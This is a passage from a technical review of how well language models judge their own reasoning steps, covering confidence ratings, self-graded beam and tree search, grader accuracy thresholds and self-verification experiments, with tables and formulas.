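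In a preliminary test on 120 questions, asking for the confidence in a separate message, after the model had written its answer and evidence, more than doubled the calibration error for triplets, from 10.1 to 24.6 points after rescaling. The paper doesn't identify the model used for this test. If the result holds elsewhere, asking later is not a reliable way to correct overconfidence in the ratings a model gives as it writes.

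### Adding doubt after a step

A model that does not lower its own confidence at an error may still react to a low number in its context. To test this, Theron cut solutions off just after the text of the first wrong step and set both percentages to 95%, 50% or 10%. In the program for Grace and Alex, the new values would follow the fourth line, which calculates 502. The model then continued the solution eight times. Any difference between the results at 95% and 10% must come from the number, because the rest of the text is identical.

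Half the runs used the original prompt. The other half added a rule that the model should re-examine the earlier steps and fix any error if its On-track rating was below 50%. For comparison, Theron also inserted 95% or 10% after sound steps at similar positions in error-free solutions. The four models wrote 27,568 continuations in total. The table gives the percentage that reached the right answer, first with 95% inserted and then with 10%.

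| Model and prompt | After a wrong step | After a sound step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 21.2 → 27.5 | 92.6 → 89.1 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the rule | 23.0 → 38.0 | 89.8 → 84.0 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 10.6 → 20.8 | 81.8 → 68.8 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the rule | 16.6 → 32.5 | 76.2 → 53.4 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 4.7 → 8.4 | 69.7 → 62.1 | 67.3% |
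| Mistral-7B, with the rule | 6.9 → 9.4 | 69.3 → 58.3 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4, original | 2.0 → 24.5 | 93.8 → 75.7 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4, with the rule | 3.5 → 38.5 | 90.3 → 81.2 | 20.5% |

Replacing a model's own rating of a wrong step with 10% led to more right answers in every model and under both prompts. Models sometimes reach the right answer without this change, because sampling produces a different continuation each time. With their own ratings and the original prompt, Qwen reached the right answer in 21.4% of continuations and Llama in 13.4%, so the effect of the 10% rating should be measured as the gain over these rates.

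Inserting a statement that the step was wrong usually worked better than a low rating. Under the original prompt, the statement raised the share of right answers to 37.0% for Qwen, 35.2% for Llama, 13.3% for Mistral and 43.0% for Phi-4. With the rule in the prompt, a 10% rating did nearly as well as the statement for every model except Mistral. Most attempts at repair still failed, even though the problems were all ones the model sometimes solved.

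After a correct step, the same 10% rating led all four models to reach fewer right answers, though Phi-4's loss under the rule could be due to chance. With the rule in the prompt and a 10% rating, Llama used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate" in 92.3% of continuations after wrong steps and 91.7% after correct ones. Phi-4 used such words in 83.5% of continuations in both cases. The low rating made these two models reconsider about as often after correct steps as after wrong ones.

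Qwen did not follow the rule precisely either. The rule applied only below 50%, but at exactly 50% Qwen used such words in 49.4% of continuations after wrong steps, about as often as at 10%.

### How often a warning must be right

A monitor that inserts a low rating will sometimes flag a sound step. With π, the share of its flags that fall on wrong steps (its precision), and the gain G and loss L defined earlier, the average change in right answers per flag is:

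$$\Delta = \pi G - (1-\pi)L$$

This is zero at the break-even precision, L / (G + L).

When Llama has the rule in its prompt, a 10% rating raises the share of right answers after a wrong step from 16.6% to 32.5%, so G is 15.9 points. After a correct step, it lowers the share from 76.2% to 53.4%, so L is 22.8 points. The break-even precision is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 58.9%. Each flag lowers accuracy by an average of 3.5 points if half the flags are right, and raises it by an average of 4.3 points if 70% are right.

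Drops in Llama's own confidence would rarely be precise enough to identify errors. Its confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of its errors and at 4.1% of the matching sound steps. For 58.9% of these drops to occur at errors, about 40% of the steps checked would have to be first errors. The drops would also miss 91% of the errors.

The rule that tells the model to re-examine its work lowers the break-even precision for Qwen and Phi-4 because they repair more errors, but raises it for Mistral, which repairs few errors and loses more right answers. The 20.5% figure for Phi-4 is uncertain because it depends on a loss measured from only 18 sound prefixes.

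These figures also assume that the monitor flags the first wrong step immediately. Theron did not test warnings placed before the error or several steps after it. A late warning may be less useful, because by then the model has written more text that depends on the mistake.

### Confidence and decisions

Confidence also affected what models did in other experiments, even when it predicted success poorly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before accepting or declining each contract, the model stated its chance of success. The researchers selected the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of getting one it could solve.

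Models tended to accept a contract when their stated chance of success was above a certain level and decline it when the chance was below. But the stated chances were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. After seeing their earlier failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and made much more money. Their ability to tell which tasks they could solve improved only slightly, so most of the extra profit came from greater caution. Inserting a low rating into a solution similarly makes a model more cautious without helping it judge which steps are wrong.

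Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and calculated its confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, not to answer. GPT-4o chose this option for 57% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%.

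To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence answers. Adding this difference while the model answered new questions lowered its abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. But they chose the 50 answers by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to abstain rather than confidence in the answer.

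Stated confidence also helped predict when GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities. However, it was worse than token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers. The researchers conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal signal. Such a signal would fit Theron's third explanation, but the study used single answers to factual questions, so it doesn't show that a model has a similar signal when it makes a mistake halfway through a calculation.

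### Confidence during long software tasks

The best evidence from larger models concerns success on a whole task rather than the correctness of each step. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude configurations 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing reported bugs in software projects. The models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a Python script. After each call, they stated the chance that they would eventually fix the bug. The researchers told them in the prompt that they would be evaluated on the accuracy of these estimates.

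These estimates differ from step confidence because a model can make a faulty edit and still be right to expect success if it is likely to find and repair the mistake. It can also make a correct edit on a task that is beyond its ability. The experiment has no labels for individual edits, so it can't show whether confidence falls after a faulty one.

All ten configurations were overconfident, and most did not become less so as they worked through a task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The configurations with reasoning switched on, including o1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

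Discrimination, or how well the estimates separated successes from failures, improved during the task for all the OpenAI configurations except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. For the Sonnet models, it improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which helped at first, but later also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Several Sonnet models discriminated significantly better when asked again after submitting their work.

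## Choosing steps by self-evaluation in beam search and tree search

A search program has a model propose several versions of the next step, collects a grade for each and continues from the highest-graded. The grades mainly have to rank the candidates correctly, as when choosing among complete solutions.

### Beam search over steps

Without search, a model commits to each step as soon as it writes it. Beam search develops k partial solutions, called beams, in parallel. In each round, the program extends each beam in n ways, scores the n × k candidates, and keeps k of them. With k = 1 and n = 1, this is ordinary sampling.

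Traditional beam search extends a text one token at a time and scores it by its probability, which favours likely text over correct text. The program that Xie and colleagues designed extends a solution by a whole step and includes the model's own grade in the score. For a partial solution of T steps, the score is:

$$E = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s^t \mid x, s^{1:t-1})^{\lambda}\; C(s^t)^{1-\lambda}$$

P is the model's probability of generating step t, and C is its grade for that step, which is the probability it assigns to "(A) Correct". The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5, so each step multiplies the score by the square root of P × C.

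The search can keep the k best candidates or draw k of them at random, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(E/τ). As in token sampling, a temperature τ near zero almost always keeps the best candidates, while higher values let some weaker ones through. This keeps the solutions varied, which helps if the final answer is chosen by majority vote. For solutions written as programs, τ started at 0.5 and halved after every step.

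Suppose k = 2 and n = 2, and the model has written two lines for the problem about Grace and Alex. Beam A contains `grace_weight = 125` and `alex_weight = 2`, with a score of 0.60. Beam B contains `grace_weight = 125` and `four_times = 4 * grace_weight`, with a score of 0.50. The table shows invented scores for the next line.

| Candidate for line three | P | C | √(P × C) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
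| A: `weight_multiplier = 4` | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| A: `alex_total = alex_weight + 4 * grace_weight` | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| B: `alex_weight = four_times - 2` | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B: `alex_weight = four_times + 2` | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If τ is close to zero, the program keeps the candidates with 0.43 and 0.40 and drops both lines that wrongly add the 2. By the third line, τ would have fallen to 0.125, and the four candidates would have chances of 52%, 4%, 40% and 4% of being drawn first.

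The search keeps beam A despite its misleading second line because no wrong calculation has followed from it yet. If the model next writes the faulty addition and grades it at 5%, the search will probably drop the beam. If the model grades the addition at 95%, as the models in Theron's experiments typically did with their errors, the search may select the beam and return the answer 627.

### What the search achieved in 2023

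Xie and colleagues ran the search on Codex with k = 5 and n = 16, so it chose among 80 candidates at each step. The table gives the results on GSM8K for solutions written as programs.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no search | 72.0% | 0.3k |
| Self-graded beam search, one program | 80.2% | 27.7k |
| Majority vote among sampled programs | 80.4% | 7.4k |
| Self-graded beam search with a majority vote | 85.5% | 550.0k |

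The search improved accuracy by 8.2 points for a single program and by 5.1 points when combined with voting. (The 6.34% in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 80.4% to 85.5%.) However, a plain majority vote was as accurate as the single-program search and used about a quarter of the tokens. The token counts for the search include the text Codex read for grading, while those for the other methods include only generated text.

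To compare the two methods at similar compute, Xie and colleagues used Llama-2 13B, reduced n to 2 and kept three or four beams. Both methods used several solutions per problem.

| Task | Majority vote | Self-graded search | Tokens, vote | Tokens, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8% | 46.1% | 13.9k | 12.6k |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30.7% | 31.5% | 6.6k | 6.0k |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 71.2% | 74.6% | 5.9k | 5.0k |
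| ASDiv (word problems) | 66.2% | 67.7% | 2.7k | 2.5k |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 43.7% | 49.6% | 1.9k | 1.2k |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 71.0% | 70.6% | 2.7k | 2.6k |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 74.0% | 1.2k | 1.2k |

The search did better on all five mathematical tasks but not on the two commonsense tasks. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the shorter reasoning chains in commonsense questions, which leave fewer chances to stop errors from accumulating. Codex's grades were also less informative on commonsense questions, where they barely differed between right and wrong solutions, than on arithmetic, where they differed substantially.

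The search raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points for solutions with fewer than seven steps and by 9.8 points for those with at least nine. The longer solutions failed more often to begin with, and the search removed a similar share of failures in both groups, 39% in the short group and 36% in the long one. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that grading works better on long solutions.

#### How much the grades contributed

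Most of the gain for a single program did not depend on self-grading. When Xie and colleagues scored steps only by generation probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 77.1%, which is 5.1 points above the result without search. Adding the grades brought it to 80.2%, a further 3.1 points. With the grades alone, it was 74.5%. (The paper's main formula attaches λ to the generation probability, but its appendix attaches λ to the grade, and the labels on these results follow the appendix.)

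Surprisingly, the grades did worse on their own, even though they separated correct finished solutions from incorrect ones better than generation probability did. A possible reason is that the two scores are wrong in different cases. Codex gave low grades to some sound programs over details such as variable names, and high grades to some faulty reasoning that looked plausible. A candidate needs reasonable values on both scores for their product to be high, so combining them may filter out some of these mistakes.

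More accurate grading also can't help if the candidate steps are all alike. On an object-counting task, Codex was right 96.7% of the time without search and 96.8% with it. Xie and colleagues suggest that a confident model produces too little variety for the search to find a better solution.

### Tree search and backtracking

Beam search can't return to a partial solution it has discarded, while tree search can because it stores partial solutions as branches of a tree. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to propose the branches and to judge how promising they were.

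"Tree of Thoughts" tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. After each equation, GPT-4 judged whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collected three judgements per candidate and kept the five best candidates at each of the three steps. The grades measure whether a step can still lead to 24, not whether its arithmetic is correct. For example, 13 − 4 = 9 is correct, but it is useless if the remaining numbers can't reach 24.

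On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought, 45% when the search kept one candidate per step and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first equation, so comparing possible first steps could prevent many failures. GPT-4 solved 49% when it sampled 100 chains per game and a game counted as solved if any chain was right. This cost $0.47 per game, compared with $0.74 for the search.

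Yao and colleagues tested how much good proposals and good grades each matter by replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time. The search solved 64% of the games when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 graded them, and 31% with the roles reversed. Proposing good steps was therefore the harder part of this task. Grading may be unusually easy here, since a model can often confirm a promising set of numbers by trying a few combinations.

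On 5 × 5 crosswords, the program used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until GPT-4 judges that one of the remaining clues is impossible to fill. The program then backtracks to the previous state and tries another word. This search got 60% of words right, compared with 15.6% for a chain of thought, and solved four of the 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got only 20% of words right.

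GPT-4's grades also made the program abandon correct solutions. The puzzles contained rare words, such as "agend", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from dropping branches that GPT-4 judged impossible, it found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the normal search had not solved within its 100 steps. However, it submitted only one of the four as its answer, and it got fewer words right overall than with pruning. Pruning saved enough effort to be worthwhile on average.

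#### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a step by playing out what might follow. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) applied it to LLaMA-33B in a method called RAP. The model proposes steps, predicts their results and supplies some of the rewards. Each iteration has four phases:

1. Selection: the program follows existing branches from the start of the problem to the end of one branch.
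2. Expansion: the model proposes several next steps and predicts the result of each.
3. Simulation: the program continues from there to a complete solution, choosing the step with the highest reward each time.
4. Back-propagation: the program uses the rewards along this path to update the estimated value of every step on it.

During selection, the program chooses the branch with the highest value of:

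$$Q + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}}$$

Q is the branch's estimated reward, N is the number of visits to the current point, m is the number of visits to the branch, and w sets the weight on exploration. Suppose w = 1 and N = 10. A branch with Q = 0.8 and eight visits scores 1.34, while one with Q = 0.5 and two visits scores 1.57. The program picks the second branch because it has visited that branch less often. The search can therefore return later to a branch that got a low early grade.

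RAP's reward differs by task. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, it is the probability that LLaMA answers "Yes" when asked whether a reasoning step is correct. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* notes that RAP grades only the current state and action, not the whole trace, which keeps the compute needed for grading low. On 500 puzzles, RAP gave the right final answer 94.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a majority vote among 20 samples. Its whole proof was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a single chain of thought. Each step in these puzzles applies one stated rule to one fact, so it is probably easier to check than a step in a word problem.

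On GSM8K, RAP has LLaMA break a problem into smaller questions. LLaMA grades how useful each question is, not whether its answer is correct, and the reward combines this grade with the agreement among several sampled answers to the question. After ten iterations, RAP solved 48.6% of the problems, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten samples. This comparison favours RAP, because one iteration takes far more computation than one sample. Hao and colleagues also report large gains on block-stacking puzzles, but the rewards there came from the probability of each move and a count of satisfied goals, with no self-grading.

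### How accurate the grades must be

The value of a grade depends on how much more often correct steps pass than wrong ones. Let a be the share of proposed steps that are correct, u the share of correct steps that the grader accepts, and v the share of wrong steps that it accepts. Of all proposed steps, a fraction au is correct and accepted, and (1 − a)v is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted steps that are correct is therefore:

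$$\frac{au}{au + (1-a)v}$$

Suppose 80% of proposed steps are correct, the grader accepts 90% of those, and the program resamples each step until the grader accepts a candidate. The table shows the result if these rates hold at every step.

| Wrong steps accepted | Accepted steps that are correct | Chance of ten correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| No grading | 80.0% | 11% |
| 60% | 85.7% | 21% |
| 26% | 93.3% | 50% |
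| 10% | 97.3% | 76% |

A grader that accepts 60% of wrong steps still leaves an error in about four out of five ten-step solutions. Accepting all the correct steps instead of 90% of them would raise the chance of ten correct steps only from 21% to 25%. Rejecting a correct step mainly requires more computation to sample another, whereas accepting a wrong step can ruin the solution.

Written as odds, the formula shows that only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters:

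$$\frac{\text{accepted and correct}}{\text{accepted and wrong}} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{u}{v}$$

If a program rejected every step at which Llama-3.1-8B's trajectory confidence dropped by at least 10 points, Theron's figures imply that it would accept 95.9% of correct steps and 91.3% of incorrect ones, a ratio of only 1.05. If 80% of proposed steps were correct, this filter would raise the share of accepted steps that are correct from 80% to 80.8%, and the chance of ten correct steps in a row from 11% to 12%.

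### Tests of the accuracy that tree search needs

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how search results depend on the quality of the grades. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K. The researchers compared three ways of using a grader:

- Re-ranking samples several complete programs and returns the one with the highest grade.
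- Iterative correction revises a program repeatedly and uses the grades to choose among the revisions.
- Tree search builds a program line by line, or clause by clause for queries. It completes each partial program several times and gives the new step the highest grade among those completions.

To control the grader's accuracy, Chen and colleagues first simulated one that used the right result to score but inverted its score at random with a chosen probability. When the grader was right at most 80% of the time, tree search did worse than the other two methods. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to beat them. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

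Real graders mostly fell short of this level. Chen and colleagues measured how often a grader scored a correct program above a wrong one for the same task, where chance is 50%. When CodeLlama-13B graded its own programs by the probability of "Yes", it did so 62.2% of the time on GSM8K, 58.2% on Spider and 49.4% on Bird. GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8% on GSM8K but only about 76% on the database tasks, Spider and Bird. These figures are not quite on the same scale as the simulated accuracy, so 90% is only a rough threshold.

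The table shows the share of GSM8K problems solved with each grader. Without any search, CodeLlama-13B solved 39.4%.

| Grader | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 39.7% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, plus the result of running the program | 42.8% | 42.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.0% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, plus the result of running the program | 47.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
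| Perfect simulated grader | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

Tree search has the highest figure in every row, but Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems because it was slow. They found no statistically significant difference between tree search and re-ranking, even with the perfect grader. On Spider, using CodeLlama's own grades gave worse results than writing one query by greedy decoding, which solved 62.3%. Re-ranking solved 57.5% and tree search 55.5%.

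In half of a sample of 50 pairs that CodeLlama-13B ranked wrongly on Bird, it had preferred a query that could not run. When the grader rejected such queries and also saw the results of running the others, its accuracy on Bird rose from 49.4% to 79.6%. Running the code is a form of external verification, so the improvement does not show that self-grading works.

Tree search also had trouble recovering when a wrong partial program received a high grade, because it kept extending that program and hardly explored the alternatives. Chen and colleagues examined cases that re-ranking solved and tree search did not when both used the strongest graders with access to execution results. Grading errors explained 17 of 28 such cases on Spider, 12 of 24 on Bird and 6 of 9 on GSM8K. In the rest, the search stopped before finding a correct program.

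### Why searching harder can make results worse

A larger search gives the program more chances to find a good step, but also more chances to find a bad step with an unusually high grade. Because the program keeps the steps with the highest grades, it picks out these bad steps even if they are rare.

Suppose 80% of candidates are correct, and the grader gives all of them a grade of 90%. It gives 98% of the wrong candidates a grade of 50% and the other 2% a grade of 99%. A correct candidate then outranks a wrong one 98% of the time, so the grader has an AUROC of 0.98. The table shows how often the candidate with the highest grade is correct.

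| Candidates per step | Highest-graded candidate is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 92.3% |
| 100 | 67.0% |

With four candidates, at least one is nearly always correct, and it is unlikely that any wrong one is overgraded. With 100, there is a 33% chance that at least one wrong candidate has the 99% grade, in which case the program will choose it. Searching over 100 candidates therefore does worse than taking a single step at random, despite the grader's excellent AUROC. For large searches, the grader's reliability at the top of its scale matters more than its average ability to rank steps.

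Zhou and colleagues observed a decline of this kind in beam searches guided by trained scorers. With a process reward model choosing the steps, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 43.2% of the 500 MATH problems with a search size of 4, 44.0% with 8, 40.0% with 20 and 23.0% with 100. With their gain-based evaluator, accuracy rose steadily from 57.4% to 73.6% over the same range. Larger searches therefore make flaws in the scorer matter more, but they are not harmful in themselves. The experiment did not include self-grading.

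Self-grading may be more vulnerable to misreadings. The score used by Xie and colleagues includes the model's probability of writing a step and its grade for that step, and a single misreading can raise both. A majority vote at the end offers some protection because an overgraded solution then counts as only one vote.

The 10.2% result for iterative correction in Chen and colleagues' GSM8K experiment is an extreme case of selecting outputs that were mistakenly graded too high. When asked to fix a program, CodeLlama-13B often copied it and added explanations in English. The explanations repeated words from the problem, which raised the grade, but they also stopped the program from running. The procedure chose revisions with higher grades, so it replaced working programs with broken ones. Rejecting programs that could not run largely removed the problem.

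### Trained scorers and longer grading

Later studies suggest that a model can grade better if it reasons before giving a verdict. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compared how well prompted models and trained process reward models find the first error in a solution on *ProcessBench*. The table gives their scores out of 100. Missed errors and false alarms both lower the score.

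| Grader | One pass over the solution | Each step separately |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 79.3 |

For comparison, trained process reward models scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length but not to grade, scored slightly higher than the larger one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored far below both. Checking each step separately takes more computation, but it helped more than using a similar amount on repeated passes over the whole solution.

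The extra computation can be worthwhile. With the same total computation, choosing among eight solutions with reasoning graders gave results 4.3 to 6.6 points better than choosing among 64 with trained scorers that give no reasoning. With fewer candidates, there are also fewer grading mistakes that could lead to a wrong choice. But the *ProcessBench* solutions came from several other models, and the selection test compared complete solutions, so neither test measures how well a model can guide a search by grading its own steps.

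Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that more recent systems still have difficulty choosing among finished attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, which tests command-line tasks, a perfect selector could solve 98.9% of the tasks by choosing from all the attempts on the benchmark's leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a grader, preferred a successful attempt to a failed one only about 73% to 78% of the time.

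Coarse grades caused part of the difficulty. When a grader wrote a single whole-number score, 27% of comparisons were ties. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Using 20 score levels rather than one raised the comparisons' accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Ties can also mislead a tree search. Chen and colleagues examined 25 database questions that iterative correction solved with a perfect grader but tree search did not. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen the wrong partial query from several with equal scores.

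Search is also harder when models write long reasoning traces, which don't divide neatly into steps. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that attempts to extend process reward models to such traces have had limited success. Its method searches over blocks of text, guided by a separately trained model that scores the trace at every token and doesn't require steps to be defined. Xie, Yao, Hao, Chen and their colleagues tested models that wrote short solutions, so the gains they found may not carry over to models that already explore alternatives and revise their work within a single long trace.

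## Whether a model can find its own errors without outside help

A search program can work with a grader that only ranks candidates. A user with a single solution and no reference answer needs the model to find the mistakes in that solution. The case for expecting it to do so has three premises:

1. Checking a step is often easier than producing it.
2. When a model checks a step, it can use skill or computation that it did not use when it wrote the step.
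3. The mistakes a model makes in checking are not too closely tied to the mistakes it makes in writing.

If all three hold, a model can find errors by checking its own work again, without new outside information. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when the model then revises its work without outside feedback. This requires the model to both find errors and repair them, so comparing accuracy before and after revision doesn't show which of the two failed.

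### Whether checking is easier than writing

Some steps are much easier to check than to produce. Finding a root of x³ − 4x − 15 = 0 takes some searching, but checking that x = 3 is a root takes one substitution: 27 − 12 − 15 = 0. A missing case in a proof is harder to spot. Suppose a model is asked to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It writes n = 2k, shows that 4k² + 2k is even, and stops. Every line is valid, but the proof leaves out odd numbers. To notice this, a checker has to work out what cases the proof needs, which is part of writing it.

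Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model gains from checking with a quantity they call the generation-verification gap. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that checks them, it is:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

J(f) is the accuracy of f's answers. J(f[w_g]) is the accuracy after a program uses g's grades to drop or down-weight some of the answers to each question. In self-verification, f and g are the same model. If 60% of a model's answers are right before filtering and 70% are right after, the gap is 10 points.

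Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models without assistant training, and had each model grade each of its own answers once. The table shows two tasks with sharply different results. For trivia, it gives the result from the better of two filters.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | +0.8 points |
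| Trivia (Natural Questions) | Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | +0.3 points |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

Checking a trivia answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it, so filtering barely helped. This is compatible with the finding that stated confidence is fairly informative for recalled facts, because a model can be less confident on questions it tends to get wrong and still be unable to pick the right answer to any one of them.

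More surprisingly, only the largest models, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, gained much from checking sudoku, even though checking a filled grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw examples of checking mathematics during training but not of checking sudoku.

The idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from complexity theory, which compares algorithms for the two tasks. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that this idea is irrelevant to language models to the extent that they retrieve approximate matches from their training instead of running an algorithm.

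Their tests of GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, support this objection. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of valid plans. In Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic but disguised names for the objects and actions, it rejected 97% of valid plans. The checking procedure was the same in both versions, so the unfamiliar wording caused the difficulty.

The premise can still hold for particular models and tasks. On GSM8K and MATH, Song and colleagues found that medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before grading. The gap also grew with pretraining compute when measured relative to the room left for improvement. But a positive gap shows only that a model favours right answers, not that it can locate a faulty step. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models that solve maths problems well still struggle to find the first error in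 a student's solution, even when given a correct solution for comparison.

### What a second look can add

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. Their explanation for why revision fails is that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already give its best response for that prompt and decoding method on the first try. Asking for feedback adds text to the prompt but no new facts about the problem, and it may steer the model away from its best answer.

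However, a model can have all the information it needs and still not have worked out the answer. The problem about Grace and Alex determines the answer, 623, but the model still has to calculate it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can do more by writing more. When it grades a finished solution in a second pass, it can also use later lines as evidence. Sampling doesn't always pick the most probable step, so a second pass may produce an answer to which the model already assigned a higher probability.

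Extra computation can improve checking without new information or training. When Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare finished attempts, averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. The attempts came from other systems, so these results are not evidence that a model can check its own work.

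In Song and colleagues' study, the models graded their own answers. Three ways of asking Qwen-2 72B for a grade produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points, so the same model judged some answers differently depending on the prompt.

This source of improvement soon runs out. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The gap shrank at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

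Extra computation may also be more useful for generating independent answers than for having models criticise one another. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to GSM8K problems. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy after two rounds and nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### When writing and checking go wrong together

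Shared mistakes matter because they lead the checker to accept more of the wrong steps. Suppose 80% of steps are correct and the checker accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 30% of wrong steps, then 92% of accepted steps are correct, by the acceptance formula used earlier for search. If it accepts 80% of wrong steps, that figure falls to 82%, barely better than the 80% with no check.

A simple model shows how blind spots produce such rates. Let s be the share of wrong steps that come from a misreading the model always repeats when it checks. If it accepts 10% of the other wrong steps, the overall share it accepts is:

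$$v = s + 0.1(1-s)$$

Suppose a checker always accepts a share s of wrong steps and accepts 10% of the rest. If s is 22%, it accepts about 30% of all wrong steps, and if s is 78%, it accepts about 80%. Repeating the check may reduce the 10%, but it can't reduce s.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides evidence that accepting wrong solutions limits how much models gain from self-checking. The study covers 37 models and nine datasets, and measures the improvement from sampling solutions until a checker accepts one. The improvement was small when models checked their own solutions or those of models from the same family. The paper attributes this to the false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts.

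Training a model on answers it has checked itself can also reinforce shared mistakes. In Song and colleagues' experiments, this training made a single sample more likely to be right but reduced the chance that at least one of many samples was right. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so converged on wrong ones.

However, the overlap between a model's mistakes in writing steps and its mistakes in checking them can vary. For Qwen-1.5 7B, grades from different checking methods were only weakly correlated, so some checking mistakes depended on the prompt. SelfCheck is designed to reduce the overlap by hiding the original step while the model works it out again.

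### Revision without feedback in 2023

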